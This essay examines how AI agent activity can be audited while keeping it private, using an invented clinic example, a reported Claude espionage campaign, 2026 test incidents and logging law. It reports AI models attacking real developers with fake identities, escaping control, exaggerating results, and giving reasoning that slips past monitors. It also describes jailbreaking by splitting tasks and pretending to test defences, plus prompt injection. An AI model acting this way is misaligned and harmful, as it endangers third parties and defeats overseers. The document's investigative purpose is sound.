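In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored, using Claude to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets and a handful of confirmed break-ins. The attackers divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

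This got them past the model's training until their sustained activity triggered detection. Over the next ten days the company traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

Metadata supported some of the findings. Anthropic used the pace, volume and pattern of requests to estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Requests peaked at several operations per second, faster than any human operator types. But the company could hardly have used metadata about its traffic with the attackers to work out whom to warn, since the targets would appear only in the content. The content also showed that Claude had exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

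Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data, so people did not have to read all of it. If the attackers had had a zero data retention agreement, Anthropic would have had little data from before the alarm beyond what the automated classifiers had kept. Even with its records, Anthropic could see only the part of the operation that went through Claude. Its report contains no logs, so outsiders cannot check the percentages.

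### The July 2026 test incident

AISI's own incident was much easier to investigate, because AISI held the transcripts and had no customers whose privacy it needed to protect. The institute was running cybersecurity exercises on seven models, with internet access on and the providers' misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

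The first warning came from metadata on July 28, when security software detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the conduct had started on July 25, and nobody had been monitoring the runs live. "You just don't test without monitoring," says Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He regards the lack of monitoring as the common failure in a series of such incidents at AISI and several AI companies.

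It took an hour to stop the runs and until October to explain them. AISI first had software scan the transcripts of all 122 runs and had experts analyse them by hand. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also searched older test transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar conduct it might have missed.

The explanation came from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which tested what the model would have done with better information. In a long run, the agent software periodically replaces the history with a summary, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the last summary before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation where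 its actions could not reach the internet.

With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. But when they asked it directly, with most of the same additions in place, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person, so missing information cannot fully explain the attack. Metadata alone could not have revealed this, because a model cannot continue an attack from a list of times and network addresses.

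Järviniemi and colleagues call the analysis of the model's written reasoning "crucial" to understanding the incident, but they are also wary of it. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by saying the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file meant for AI coding tools, even though many human programmers use such tools. An automated monitor that reads only the reasoning might accept this excuse. Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident with the same model for this reason. Full access to content therefore doesn't guarantee that an auditor will spot the problem.

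### What has been adopted

By then, some of what Ezell and colleagues had proposed a year earlier was in use. At AISI and Anthropic, a small number of researchers could analyse the unredacted transcripts of the July incident, while a larger group could see redacted versions. AISI is also sharing transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents.

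In a separate incident that July, OpenAI's agents had escaped the company's control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings in August, as Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR and Redwood Research quoted what the model had written as it reasoned. OpenAI's own report includes almost none of this reasoning, a difference Mowshowitz (2026) criticises in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

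Public databases have changed less. *Incident 1633* in the AI Incident Database summarises the July test in a few sentences and links to AISI's technical report. The organisations that opened their logs in 2026 did so voluntarily, mostly for tests they had run or commissioned. This is not yet a routine that a clinic could follow after a wrong delivery. Apart from what particular laws require, the clinic's manager still decides what to log and whom to show it to.

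### Does an audit need readable content?

Taken together, the two cases suggest an argument against sealing agents' records:

1. The harm shows only in the content of what an agent did.
2. It shows only when someone compares many sessions.
3. So someone must keep readable content.

The first premise is too strong as a claim about noticing harm, though it is close to true about explaining it. In the AISI case, the alarm came from network traffic. Harm also shows up in the world, as when the clinic opens a box of the wrong tablets. But AISI's staff learned only where to look from the traffic alert, and they had to open the transcript to find out what had happened. Investigators also can't rely on victims to notice harm. In other tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and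 neither had detected the access, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

The second premise fails for any harm that is complete in one step. A message with a patient's name in it is a leak as soon as it goes out, and a live monitor can hold it back without comparing it to anything. The espionage campaign is a harder case because each task looked innocent alone, but software could still have kept a short running tally for each account, such as how many networks it had probed, and deleted the text. A tally like this still holds a little content, and it works only if someone has decided beforehand what to count.

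Even if both premises were true, it would not follow that someone has to keep readable content. Comparing sessions requires some record of each one, but that record could be an automated verdict, or encrypted text whose key investigators can obtain only on certain conditions. The conclusion follows only if we also assume that nobody can know in advance what a future investigator will look for.

Good evidence supports that assumption. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts in July and found the three cases it then disclosed. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using software to flag those with signs of internet access.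 Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2 percent of the total. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

A 30-day deletion rule would have erased the January transcript by August. A stored verdict from a classifier might not have helped either, because Anthropic had believed that the model was working offline, and a classifier built on the same belief might have labeled the transcript a harmless exercise. Keeping these transcripts did not affect any customer's privacy, because they came from Anthropic's own tests, training and research. The case shows how useful old text can be to an investigator, but a customer still has to weigh that benefit against the risk of letting someone else keep the text.

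It also matters who keeps the log. After an accident, the deployer usually wants to know the cause, so its own log may be enough and the provider need not have a copy. In the espionage campaign, the attackers were the deployers and were very unlikely to hand over an honest log, so the provider's copy was far more useful. Keeping agents private therefore conflicts most with auditing them when the person who runs the agent deliberately misuses it.

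The argument largely does not apply to three of the five purposes. To stop an action, software has to read content, but nobody has to store it. Measuring use requires only totals. Checking compliance often means answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent opened a certain file, although a rule like "share only what is necessary" requires someone to read and judge. The argument applies in part to detecting misuse, with an exception for patterns that someone already knows to look for. It does apply to reconstructing an incident, because somebody has to have kept the text, though perhaps only for a limited time and with restricted access.

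### Five audits of one clinic

The clinic could have stopped the wrong order without storing anything extra. Its software could have compared the strength in each outgoing order with the strength in the patient files, and held the order when one was 10 mg and the other 5 mg. A second rule could hold any message to the supplier that contained a name from the patient list. Both checks can run on the clinic's own computers, so they would work even if the model ran under encryption. However, they catch only the problems somebody anticipated. A message about "the bus driver with the heart condition" would go through because it doesn't contain a name.

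Suppose instead that an employee is stealing painkillers and has the agent order slightly more each week than the patients need. Each order looks normal to both the provider and the supplier. A running total for each drug and each employee, kept for some months, would show the excess without any information from patients' files. The clinic needs only the number of orders per month to report how much work the agent does overall.

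To find out how 5 mg became 10 mg, an auditor needs the full text of one run: the files as the agent read them, the supplier's quote, the model's reasoning and the order. The auditor also needs the model version and, ideally, the state of the supplier's catalogue that day. The clinic has to keep all this for longer than a box may sit on a shelf. But investigating one order doesn't require opening the rest of the year's log, and nobody outside the clinic needs a permanent copy.

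The patient has a narrower, yes-or-no question, which is whether the clinic's agent sent her name to anyone else. But the clinic is under suspicion and also keeps the log, so a "no" gives her little assurance unless someone other than the clinic's manager has checked.

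## Evidence held by those an agent deals with

When a clinic's agent orders and pays for supplies, the clinic's manager controls the clinic's log, but not the supplier's or the bank's. An agent that does more than summarise files has to send something to others, who can keep a record of it. This limits how private the agent can be, however securely its provider runs the model. It also gives an auditor evidence that the deployer can't secretly change.

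### The business dinner

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, set out the privacy problem in June 2026, a day after Apple announced a new Siri that would run partly on Google's hardware. He had already pointed out in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) that encryption protects a message on its way to a device but does not control what the device does with it afterwards. His example in 2026 is an agent that plans a business dinner for six.

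The agent reads its owner's messages to learn when the guests are in town and what they can eat. One guest, Mike, is allergic to Sichuan pepper, and the messages also mention that he is having an affair. The agent then has to find a restaurant with a free table, book it and send invitations. Even if private inference works perfectly and neither Apple nor Google can read a prompt, the agent still has to query a search engine or a more powerful public model. An efficient way to do so is to send thirty facts about the guests and ask for a place that suits everyone, which gives the search company the list.

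That company may also want the list, because detailed queries are valuable to advertisers. If it also designs the agent, it can write the instructions that set how much each query contains. Green offers no evidence that any company has deliberately made an agent overshare, but an agent could do so without anyone intending it.

Outsiders can exploit the same openness through prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that a model will read. An agent is exposed when it can access private data, read text from strangers and send messages out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and the dinner agent has all three. An email could tell it to forward Mike's messages, and a TEE would run the model on that instruction like any other.

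Green's last worry is about whom the agent works for. An agent that can read everything and send messages could report its owner to the police, and it would differ from a helpful agent only in its instructions and perhaps a little extra training. The dinner argument is stronger than this forecast about law and politics because it follows from what agents have to do.

He slightly overstates the case when he says that no cryptographic method can prevent such leaks. The J.P. Morgan system described earlier encrypts labelled data before the agent receives it, so it could keep the affair secret if someone had labelled it. But hardly anyone labels text messages, and the restaurant needs to read about the allergy.

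A commenter on Green's essay disputed the premise. The commenter wrote that the software coordinating Siri's tasks runs on the device, that Siri's general knowledge comes from an index Apple compiles in advance, and that its agents cannot access the public internet, but had not kept links to the sources. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes "agentic tool-use" as running on the protected servers but does not mention internet access. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes tools that carry out actions inside apps, which is consistent with the comment but does not confirm it.

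If the commenter is right, no search engine receives the thirty facts, and an injected instruction can leak data in fewer ways. But the restaurant still receives a booking made through an app, and Mike the invitation.

### The wrong order without the clinic's log

Suppose the clinic has lost its log, the model ran in a TEE, and the auditor has only the supplier's and the bank's records.

The bank can confirm how much the clinic paid the supplier and when. If 5 mg and 10 mg tablets have different prices, the amount indicates which strength the clinic paid for, and the supplier would struggle to produce an altered invoice that still matched it. If the prices are the same, the bank's record doesn't help establish the strength.

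The supplier also has the request for a quote, the quote, the order and the packing record. If the order was for 5 mg, the warehouse packed the wrong box. If the clinic's agent asked for a quote on 5 mg and received one for 10 mg, the supplier's agent probably picked the wrong item from the catalogue, and the clinic's agent failed to notice.

If the first request was for 10 mg, the error happened before the supplier was involved, and outside evidence cannot show what caused it. The nurse may have typed the wrong number. The agent may have misread a file, lost the dose when its software summarised a long history, or followed an instruction hidden in a document. Each of these would produce the same message to the supplier, but each has a different remedy, so the clinic needs to know which one happened.

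Similarly, if the supplier's agent never asked for the patient's name, nobody outside the clinic can tell why the clinic's agent included it. One recipient's record is enough to prove that the name leaked, but proving that it went to nobody else would require records from everyone the agent could have contacted.

Outside parties are more useful for some of the other audit purposes. A bank can hold a suspicious payment, and a supplier can refuse an odd order, without seeing any prompts. Card networks can count purchases by agents if someone marks them as such. Misuse spread over many sessions is harder for them to detect because each party sees only its own dealings. The employee who steals painkillers could split the orders among three suppliers. None of the suppliers would notice anything, but the clinic's bank would have a record of all three payments.

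### Metadata and user reports

Encrypted messaging companies have for years had to police abuse without reading messages. Defenders of encryption often argue that metadata makes up for the lost content. *Outside Looking In* (2021), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, concludes that metadata analysis and user reports together can detect significant amounts of harassment, spam, disinformation and child abuse imagery, though it calls for better measurement of how well they work.

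Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, asked service providers which method they found most useful against each of 12 kinds of abuse. Thirteen people from 11 organisations answered, including staff of WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. Six of the 12 kinds are below.

| Kind of abuse | Automated scanning of content | Metadata | User reports | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
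| Child sexual abuse imagery | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Grooming and other child exploitation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bots | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

User reports came first in nine of the 12 categories. Scanning had a large lead only for child abuse imagery, and metadata never came first on its own. Some of the lead for user reports comes from services that don't scan. Among the nine respondents whose services do scan, scanning led user reports by four to two for phishing, and metadata narrowly led for bots.

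The survey collected opinions and did not measure detection rates. Many respondents came through the author's professional contacts, and the survey did not define "most useful". Even so, the results give little support to the idea that metadata alone can replace content. They give more support to relying on recipients, since a recipient who files a user report hands over content that the carrier could not read.

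But recipients don't always object. Pfefferkorn notes that some people who receive child abuse imagery want it and will not report it. A supplier happy to sell the clinic extra painkillers has no reason to complain either. Reports may also be unusable. When Twitter let users in three countries report misinformation, only about 10 percent of the reports were actionable.

### How message franking works

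A carrier that cannot read messages cannot tell whether a reported message is genuine. Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations* (2016) describes a solution called message franking, which works like a postmark on a sealed envelope. It uses HMAC, a hash computed from the text and a secret key.

1. The sender's app generates a random number N and adds it to the message. Call the result M.
2. The app computes a tag, T = HMAC(N, M). It encrypts M for the recipient and sends T alongside, outside the encryption.
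3. Facebook cannot read M. It computes a second tag, R = HMAC(K, T ‖ context), where K is a key that only Facebook holds and the context includes the sender, the recipient and the time. It forwards everything to the recipient.
4. The recipient's app decrypts M, finds N inside and recomputes T. If the two versions of T don't match, the app discards the message without showing it.
5. To report the message, the recipient sends Facebook M, N, R and the context. Facebook recomputes T, then uses K to check R.

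A recipient cannot frame someone with an invented message, because that would require a valid R, which only Facebook can make. *SoK* (2023), a review of content moderation under encryption, calls this receiver binding. Step 4 provides the reverse guarantee, sender binding, so nobody can send a message that the recipient sees but cannot report. (Researchers found a way to send an image that the recipient could not report in Facebook's first design.) Every message has its own N, so reporting one reveals nothing about the rest.

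The sender can no longer deny the message to Facebook but can still deny it to everyone else, because only someone with K can check the tag. If the clinic and the supplier used such a service, their auditor would need the carrier's help to check the tags.

Ordinary franking also doesn't stop a recipient in a dispute from reporting some messages and silently leaving out others. Suppose the supplier's agent wrote that 5 mg was out of stock and offered 10 mg, and the clinic's agent accepted. The clinic could report the offer and omit its own acceptance.

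*Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) closes this gap with four counters, which record how many messages each side has sent and received. The carrier puts the current counts on a receipt for every message sent and every message received. A moderator can use the receipts to work out the order of the reported messages and how many are missing between them. Either side can also report messages it sent itself, so the supplier could add an omitted offer or acceptance. The carrier never has to store the conversation.

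### When the recipient is also an agent

Sellers are adopting agents too. *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (McConvey, 2026) reports on new agents for both shoppers and merchants. According to *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), 10 million people in the US downloaded Meta's Muse agent within 40 days, and shopping was its most common use.

The mathematics of franking works just as well between two agents, but franking depends on somebody at the receiving end objecting. The clinic learned of its leak only because a human clerk mentioned the patient's name on the phone. The supplier's agent might have stored the name as one more detail of the order without mentioning it. It could also make the same mistake as the sender, particularly if both agents run on the same model.

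The supplier could instruct its agent to report anything suspicious. But *SoK* finds reporting attractive under encryption because the server learns nothing until one of the ends acts. If an agent automatically forwards every message that a classifier flags, nobody has decided to reveal that message. This comes close to client-side scanning, in which software checks content on a user's device before encryption or after decryption. An attacker could also use prompt injection to suppress a report or trigger a false one.

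Franking also needs a carrier to stamp the messages, and there is no carrier when two companies' agents connect directly. The agents can sign their messages instead, which makes auditing easier but removes the sender's deniability.

### Signed payment mandates

Companies have gone furthest in designing such signed evidence for payments made by agents. In an ordinary card payment, merchants, banks and card networks do not routinely share information about what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds this information in a signed record called a mandate. In April 2026, Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards.

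AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay. Each can be open, setting limits in advance, or closed, approving one specific purchase.

The manager approves open mandates on a screen that ordinary code controls, with no language model involved. These mandates contain the agent's public key and a set of limits. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* lists the available limits, which include allowed merchants, acceptable items, a budget and a range of dates. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier signs a description of it. The agent then signs closed mandates that contain a hash of that description. Before completing the sale, the supplier's software must use ordinary code to check the basket against the limits. If the mandate allows only 5 mg tablets and the basket contains 10 mg tablets, the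 software must refuse the order.

The supplier keeps the checkout mandate, while the bank's side keeps the payment mandate, which identifies the basket only by its hash. AP2 requires the supplier to use a kind of signature that includes randomness, so that the bank cannot guess the basket from its hash. The agent also shows each party only the limits that party has to check. In a dispute, an auditor can combine the two mandates and use the hashes to confirm that they concern the same purchase.

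This kind of evidence should show what a user approved without anyone having to rely on a company's private logs, as Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, expects. But the agent drafts the mandate, so if it has misread 5 mg as 10 mg, the manager sees "10 mg" on the screen and may well approve it. Every signature would then be valid, and the manager would appear to have ordered the wrong tablets. The protocol does not cover how an agent works out what its user wants, how long the parties must keep mandates, or how an investigator obtains them. A patient's name in a separate message to the supplier would not appear in a mandate.

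A single mandate also can't easily enforce a limit on a total that builds up over time. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent with a $300 monthly grocery budget. The first three purchases may stay within the budget and the fourth may exceed it, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

In September 2026, EMVCo, a technical body owned by six card networks, proposed a shared service that would track such limits across merchants. A similar running total could expose the painkiller thefts. It would also create a new central record of what people have told their agents to buy. The proposal is a draft and, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*, imposes no new requirements on subscription merchants yet.

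Few businesses can use any of this evidence so far. Lumar's *AP2*, a vendor's guide last checked in July 2026, describes adoption as "early pilots". In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, describes real deployments but also hesitation whenever the stakes are high. For now, an auditor of the clinic's order would more likely work from an invoice, a few messages and a bank statement.

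## Legal duties to keep, delete and hand over agent records

The clinic's manager decides what the agent logs and who may see it, except where a law or a court decides. Debates about private AI often confuse three legal duties that have different effects. A duty to hand over records applies only to what a company already holds, while a duty to keep records ensures that the company has records to hand over. A duty to be able to decrypt, which some governments want to impose on makers of encrypted products, would rule out certain designs.

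A provider that has made itself unable to read its customers' prompts can obey an order to hand over what it holds, because it holds very little. Duties to keep records are a bigger problem for private agents, and how big depends largely on who must keep the records and in what form.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Two lists define these systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Annex III covers sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, policing, migration and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, mainly where it serves as a safety component.

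Three articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The relevant events are those that help people spot risks or major changes in the system and monitor it in use.
- Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep these logs for at least six months.
- Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer.

Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. In the clinic's case, that would be the seller of the agent software, even if another company runs the model.

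Articles 19 and 26(6) apply only to logs that the party controls, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. So under private inference, where the company that runs the model cannot read or store the prompts, the deployer can keep the log instead. But a high-risk agent that keeps no log anywhere would break Article 12.

The clinic's ordering agent probably falls outside both lists. Restocking a cupboard is not one of the sensitive uses, and software that counts tablets is unlikely to be a medical device, though software that recommends doses might be. The Act would then require no logs, even if the agent sent the clinic the wrong drug.

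Even for high-risk systems, the Act is vague about what to record. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets a minimum only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. For all other systems, the company must decide which events matter. The article does not require it to store every prompt and answer.

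None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason for the changes.

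Two of those standards concern logging: the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European EN 18229-1, which refers to it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that by June 5 the international standard had just reached its final draft, while the European one was still at the stage where national bodies comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists the international standard as a final draft.

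An earlier draft gives an idea of what companies will have to record. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, systems should log their routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. The entries should cover errors, failed operations, retries, times and components, and include user IDs only "where privacy permits". The draft sets no fixed format.

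A log designed around errors would be more useful for explaining a server crash than the clinic's order. The agent asked for 10 mg tablets, the supplier's agent accepted, and the payment went through, so the software detected no error. To explain the order, the clinic would have to record the doses the agent read and wrote. The draft seems to let each company decide whether to do so based on its own risk assessment.

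### Deletion under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what the clinic may put in its log. Under the principle of data minimisation, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. It must also delete or anonymise the data when that purpose ends. People can ask an organisation to erase their data earlier, but it can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

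For a high-risk system, the AI Act's six-month retention requirement would usually override a request to erase an entry that the Act requires, although Article 26(6) allows data protection law to set a different period. The clinic's ordering agent is probably not high-risk, so the clinic needs its own reason for everything it keeps. Tracing a wrong order is a good reason to keep the dose, the supplier's quote and the model's reasoning for some months, but a weak one for keeping a second copy of every patient file the agent opened. The log could instead record which version of which file the agent read, as long as the patient-file system keeps old versions.

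The GDPR also gives the patient the right to ask the clinic for a copy of her data and to ask who has received it. In January 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an organisation must normally name the actual recipients if someone asks. So the clinic has to tell her whether its agent sent her name to the supplier. The GDPR gives her no technical means of checking the clinic's answer, but she could complain to a data protection authority, which has the power to inspect the records.

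### Encrypted and hashed entries

A log of encrypted entries can satisfy both laws if somebody holds the key for as long as the log must be kept. Without a key, nobody could use the log to spot risks, which is the purpose of Article 12. Providers must also give the authorities access to the logs on request, as datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* explains, and an unreadable file would probably not count as access.

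Under the GDPR, encryption is a security measure, not a substitute for deletion. Encrypted entries remain personal data for anyone who has the key, so the clinic must still limit what it records and how long it keeps the entries. But encryption makes deletion easier. If the clinic encrypts each run under a separate key, destroying that key makes every backup of the run unreadable.

Hashes alone would not satisfy the AI Act, because they don't show what an agent did. They are a useful supplement to the records and reveal later edits. But a hash of a patient's name may be personal data, because names are easy to guess. Adding a secret random value to the name before hashing it helps, provided the clinic destroys that value when it deletes the text.

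France's data protection authority, the CNIL, considered a similar arrangement in its 2018 guidance on blockchains, whose old entries nobody can remove. It concluded that destroying the secret behind a keyed hash comes close to the effect of erasure. The guidance is not a ruling, and it concerns blockchains rather than agent logs.

The most defensible design is therefore a short encrypted log at the clinic, with hashes held elsewhere and a fixed date for destroying the keys. It depends on the clinic being honest about what goes into the log. The rules may change, because proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when White & Case wrote about the AI Act's new dates.

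### What US investigators can demand

The United States has no general federal law that requires providers to keep prompts and answers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, the main law on access to stored messages, bars companies that carry or store communications for the public from voluntarily disclosing their content, with exceptions such as a user's consent or a life-threatening emergency. It also specifies what the authorities need to compel disclosure.

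| What investigators want | What they usually need | Example from the clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic account details | A subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval | Who pays for the account |
| Other metadata | A court order based on specific facts | When the agent sent requests, and how large they were |
| Content | A warrant based on probable cause | Patient files, the model's reasoning, the order |

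The US Stored Communications Act lets investigators obtain some older content without a warrant, but large providers have insisted on warrants since a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires them for email. While they apply for a warrant, investigators can also require a company to preserve an account's existing records for 90 days, renewable once, but the company doesn't have to start collecting new ones.

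Congress wrote the Act decades before chatbots existed, and it may not cover them. One difficulty is that OpenAI is arguably the recipient of a ChatGPT prompt, whereas an email company carries messages between people. The Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure. In an order of December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT or that the company cannot consent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Her ruling faulted OpenAI's argument but did not finally settle the question.

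Whether the Act covers chatbots matters particularly in private lawsuits. Courts have generally read the Act as preventing a party to a civil case from getting messages directly from an email company, so the party has to ask the account holder. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, a party could seek chat records directly from the chatbot company.

*Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion among companies, civil society groups and academics. One speaker pointed out that AI tools connected to email, workplace chat or a browser may have access to private messages, screenshots and login credentials. The Act clearly protects an email held by the email company, but the same text may have weaker protection at the AI company once an agent has copied it into a prompt. What a government can get in practice depends on whether the AI company keeps the text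 and can link it to a user.

### Reporting child abuse material without searching for it

US law imposes one firm duty on providers to report what users do. A provider with actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The provider must also preserve the contents of the report for a year. The statute states that it does not require providers to monitor users or search for such material.

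This limit exists for practical reasons as well as privacy. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches private messages. If a law forced companies to search those messages, a defendant could argue that the companies were acting for the government without a warrant, and a court might exclude the evidence.

A provider that cannot read prompts therefore does not break this law by failing to find abuse material in them. But if a recipient sends the provider an abuse image that an agent produced, the provider must report it. A company that scans its users' files will have more to report than one that doesn't, which gives companies an odd incentive not to look. The statute defines providers by the same categories as the Stored Communications Act, so doubts about whether a chatbot fits them could extend to the reporting duty.

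### Chatbot records as evidence

TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* describes a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in only 12 public court cases over two years. This count is a minimum, because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. OpenAI gave the authorities data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

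Investigators usually use a warrant to get a known suspect's records, but they can also use one to find out who wrote a particular record. Abdalla describes a child safety case in which a ChatGPT user shared prompts in an anonymous chat with an undercover officer. The government then asked OpenAI who had written them. Abdalla considers this request narrow and justified, but warns that governments could misuse the method. A request for everyone who had asked about a banned medicine would work the same way. OpenAI could not answer either request if it were unable to read or search its users' prompts.

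Providers sometimes contact law enforcement without being asked. In Palm Beach County, Florida, OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Local police then found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. The messages she had received would have been much weaker evidence alone, because they did not carry his name or include what he had told ChatGPT.

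In one civil case, by contrast, lawyers for four social media companies obtained the ChatGPT history of a teenager, identified as R.K.C., who had sued the companies over harm to his mental health. He had asked ChatGPT what his father meant by a remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. The teenager's lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome.

Private inference would probably not have kept that conversation out of the case. A court can order a plaintiff to produce relevant files that he can open, and most people want a chat history they can open. Likewise, if the patient sues, the court can order the clinic to produce the relevant parts of its log, even if no provider could ever read them.

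### The New York Times preservation order

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to train models that could reproduce them. Other publishers brought similar suits. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it gave real users text from their articles.

Companies in the US must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. OpenAI was still deleting conversations that its users had erased when Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered it on May 13, 2025 to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. Her order expressly included data that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete. OpenAI therefore kept conversations that users deleted that summer.

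Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the case, upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already set aside.

OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because the company stored none of their prompts and answers. Wang told OpenAI to stop deleting logs it already made, but did not require it to start recording customers whose text it never kept. A promise not to keep data therefore worked rather well against this order, though it may be weak protection against a dishonest provider.

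The parties then disputed which logs OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99 percent had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. To protect users' privacy, the judges relied on the smaller sample size, the removal of identifying details and a protective order that restricts who can read the logs. But a person can still be identifiable after software deletes names and addresses, for example if they describe having an unusual illness in a small town.

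According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the publishers have also asked for sanctions. They accuse OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content.

If OpenAI had never been able to read the conversations, the publishers, as investigators, would have lost their best evidence of what ordinary users received. They could still have prompted ChatGPT themselves, as they did before suing, but such tests show only that a model can reproduce an article, not how often it does. OpenAI also complained that the Times had used contrived prompts.

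ChatGPT users would object that a dispute over newspaper articles is a poor reason to keep millions of strangers' deleted conversations. They have the better case here, because the publishers mainly needed a count, which a supervised search could have produced without giving lawyers 20 million conversations to read. But the publishers would have had to trust whoever ran the search, and their request for sanctions shows how little they trusted OpenAI. A sealed system would also have had to start counting before anyone sued.

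### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two members of her family at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*).

OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she described scenarios of gun violence. Its staff discussed telling the police, but the company decided not to. She then opened a second account. After the shooting, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologised in a local newspaper for not alerting the police.

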